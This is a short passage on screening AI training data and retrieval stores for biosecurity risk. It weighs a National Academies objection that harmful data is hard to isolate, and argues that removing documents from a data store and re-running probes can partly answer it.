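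The National Academies object that risky data is hard to identify in advance. It is difficult to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Developers therefore can't pick out a few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting how to make a virus more harmful while preserving its ability to predict which viruses are safe for vaccines. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the National Academies expect to hold back research.

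The objection is weaker for a data store, because an operator can remove documents from a copy and run the probes again without retraining. In the worked example, this could show whether 40 documents caused the increase. An operator who tests each snapshot before release could find them before any user does. The objection still applies when the danger comes from combining harmless-looking records. If several records supply the same missing step, removing any one may change nothing, and the operator will find the combination only if one of the probes requires it.
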